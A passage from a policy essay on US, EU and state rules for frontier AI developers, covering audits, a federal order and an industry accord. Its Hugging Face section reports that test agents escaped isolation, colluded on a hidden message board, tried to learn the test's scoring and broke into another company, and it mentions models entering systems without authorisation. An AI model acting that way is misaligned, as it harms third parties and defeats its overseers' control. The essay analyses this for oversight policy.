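Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as a national standard in practice, because developers sell the same models everywhere. The standard could still change. President Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws in court, but Congress has passed no statute overriding them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026, would have barred states from adding duties on risk disclosure, audits or incident reports. Lori Trahan, one of its two sponsors, proposed in November to let stricter state laws survive, but the full text of her new version had not appeared by the end of the month (Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group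 CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026)).

### Approving the auditors

Audit requirements are only useful if competent auditors exist, and California signed two laws on AI auditors in September 2026. SB 813 requires a state agency to set criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations" with proven skill in assessing AI risk. The agency must consider each applicant's expertise and conflicts of interest, and decide when to suspend a designation. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence (CIO Dive).

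SB 813 does not require any developer to hire one of these organisations, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). A developer might still want an audit because it could help in a lawsuit over harm from a model. A judge or jury may consider that the developer had an audit under the state's standards, though that doesn't settle the case. The Illinois audits begin the same month California's criteria are due, so auditors that California has approved may find customers in Illinois.

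Auditors may accept market-rate fees from the companies they examine, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. Under a similar arrangement in the Gujarat experiment, auditors chosen and paid by factories often falsely reported that the factories were complying. California can suspend a lenient auditor only if it discovers the leniency.

### A federal order and a voluntary accord

The federal government has relied on voluntary cooperation. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which told agencies to design, within 60 days, a voluntary scheme for models with advanced hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models qualify. Developers may then give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. A draft had allowed 90 days, according to IAPP's *Unpacking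 the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*. Amodei welcomed the order in his June essay as a small step towards a greater role for government.

The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a compulsory licence or approval before release (Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026)). But ten days later, the Commerce Department made Anthropic suspend foreign users' access to two of its models (Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026)). The federal government can therefore sometimes restrict access to a model without a licensing law. Companies would find such orders harder to predict than a published standard, and perhaps harder to challenge.

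On 29 September Trump and senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred name for AI. The companies promised to monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor, and put a committee of independent directors in charge of it all (Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord names no government auditor and sets no common testing method.

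The Accord creates no new legal duty, but it might have some legal effect. The Federal Trade Commission can sue companies that deceive consumers, and it has often treated a broken public promise as deception. A promise to hire an outside auditor is specific enough for such a case. It would be much harder to prove that a company's controls were not "robust".

On 4 October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and its members include the FTC's chairman and Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic for the Department of War. The force has 120 days to recommend what role the government should play, and it will review how companies report AI incidents (STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026)). Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move* notes that the administration does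 not present the force as a conventional regulator. Neither its creation nor the Accord gave it any power over a private company.

The table sets out what each measure lets the government do to a developer. None of them lets it own a model.

| Measure | Demand information | Inspect models | Require an independent audit | Fine | Block a release | Own |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes | Yes | No, but the Commission can appoint experts | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | It can restrict or withdraw a model, but developers need no prior approval | No |
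| California SB 53 | Yes | No | No | Up to $1 million per violation | No | No |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | From auditors | No | No | None for declining an audit | No | No |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Yes | No | No | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | No | No |
| Illinois SB 315, from 2027 | Yes | No | Yes, every year from 2028 | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | No | No |
| Executive Order 14409 | If the developer volunteers | If the developer volunteers | No | No | No | No |
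| White House Accord and Super Intelligence Force | No | No | No, but the companies promise to hire an auditor | No | No | No |

### The attack on Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where developers share models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its technical report. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, investigated independently and found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored.

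SB 53 was the only one of these measures that officials could have enforced against OpenAI at the time. It covers the company's internal use of its models, but OpenAI may not have had to report the attack. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* gives the definition of a critical safety incident that California and New York share. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if someone dies or is injured. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, but the attack was far below SB 53's threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

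The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. It makes an exception for tests designed to provoke such deception. OpenAI's test was meant to provoke hacking rather than deception, so the exception might not apply. The state would still have to show that the agents deceived OpenAI. A secret message board may be evidence of deception, although agents can break a rule without trying to deceive anyone. Lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether OpenAI had to file a report.

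If OpenAI had to file a report, SB 53 gave it until 4 August, three weeks after the attack ended. The public would not have seen the report, because the bill's text exempts these filings from California's public records act. If OpenAI had broken its own published framework, the attorney general could have sought a $1 million fine. That threat might have made the company a little more careful, but no Californian official could have inspected the test or ordered OpenAI to stop it.

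The New York law would have moved the deadline to about 23 July if it had been in force, but its definition leaves the same doubt. The Illinois audit could have done more, because an auditor who examined OpenAI's test environments beforehand might have found the weakness, provided the company had promised in its framework to keep agents isolated. But an annual audit can miss a test that engineers set up the week after the auditor leaves.

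California's two laws on auditors would not have prevented the attack either. If Hugging Face had sued, OpenAI could have cited an audit under the SB 813 standards as evidence that it had been careful.

The Commission's enforcement powers began three weeks too late. The AI Act also excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. That exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but it would be a stretch to call an escape from a sealed test that. The Commission could still use what it learned from the attack if OpenAI later sold the model in Europe.

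Agencies had until 1 August to design the voluntary federal scheme. If it had been ready and OpenAI had joined, the National Security Agency might have warned the company how well the model could hack. The Accord's wording fits the incident better than that of any of the laws. Its signatories promised, eleven weeks after the attack, to ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways" (The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026)), but nobody can fine a company for breaking that promise.

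Ordinary law also applies during testing. Executive Order 14409 directs prosecutors to prioritise cases in which someone uses AI to break into a computer. But the main federal hacking statute generally requires intent, and OpenAI did not intend its agents to attack Hugging Face. Hugging Face could instead sue for negligence and seek compensation after the attack.

### Release and development

Most of these measures take full effect when a developer offers a model to outsiders. SB 53 then requires a public report on the model, and the EU's main duties begin. The 30 days of federal access are also counted back from a planned release. A company can postpone these steps by keeping a model to itself, although an unreleased model can also do harm. These rules may even give a company a small incentive to keep its best model for internal use.

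The state laws do apply to some work before release, because companies' frameworks must cover internal use and the security of unreleased weights. But each company chooses its own precautions, and the state mainly checks whether the company published and followed them. A law on development would let the government set minimum standards for training and testing, inspect the work or halt it.

Hugging Face never agreed to take part in OpenAI's experiment, which is a good argument for such a law. Other industries face rules on experiments that put people at risk. An American drug company must send its plans to the Food and Drug Administration 30 days before it first tests a new drug on people, and the agency can put the trial on hold, years before the drug goes on sale. AI regulators would also have only a few companies to watch.

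Anthropic has also reported four cases in which its models entered other organisations' systems without authorisation, and Meta has disclosed an incident of its own, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Voluntary precautions have therefore failed at three of the leading developers. These failures are weak evidence that rules can't work (premise 2), because the companies had no binding rule on containment to follow.

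A law that required a permit for every experiment could make AI less safe. Developers find dangerous abilities by testing for them, and a company that never tested whether its model could hack would have avoided the July incident. Requiring an official's approval for each test would give companies a reason to run fewer. Training is also hard to divide into stages for approval because developers run many small experiments, so an agency would need staff inside the company who understood the work.

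Officials would also have to decide before anyone knew what the model could do. Amodei connects this difficulty with the Collingridge dilemma, the observation that people often can't foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. Before training, regulators can mainly measure the planned computation, which is an increasingly poor guide to a model's ability. A rule based on it could therefore delay harmless models and miss dangerous ones.

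A government could abuse power over the development of AI more easily than power over its release. An official who stopped a training run could decide which company led the industry, and the public would have no finished model to judge the decision by. The Department of War's treatment of Anthropic shows why a company might distrust such an official's motives. Independent judges and published standards would reduce the danger, though secret evidence about an unfinished model would make the judges' work harder.

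These objections are strongest against a general permit and much weaker against a rule that developers must isolate any model being tested for hacking and let inspectors check the isolation. Developers would still decide what to train and which abilities to test for, and inspectors wouldn't have to predict what the model might do. An agency could start with the few companies large enough to fall under the state laws.

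A duty to report near-accidents would cost even less. Aviation regulators learn from mistakes that hurt nobody, whereas the state AI laws mostly require reports only after a death, an injury or signs of a coming catastrophe. Lawmakers could also require a report whenever a model enters someone else's computer without permission. OpenAI would then have had to report the July attack, however lawyers read the clause on deception. But OpenAI took a week after the attack ended to connect it with its own agents, and couldn't have reported their involvement before then. Inspectors would therefore need to check how well a developer monitors its tests as well as how well it isolates them.

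Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further. Their bills would pause work on systems trained with more than 10^25 operations until a federal review process was running, and violators could face up to 20 years in prison (Landes (2026), in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*). The pause would stop new frontier training under any owner, so the public would avoid the risks of better models but also miss their benefits, at least for a time. Both bills are still in committee.

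Mandatory safety frameworks covering both development and deployment have support in both parties, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The new Democratic majorities won't be large enough to override a veto on their own. Trump has resisted new AI rules, and the Super Intelligence Force probably won't give him its recommendations until about the start of February.
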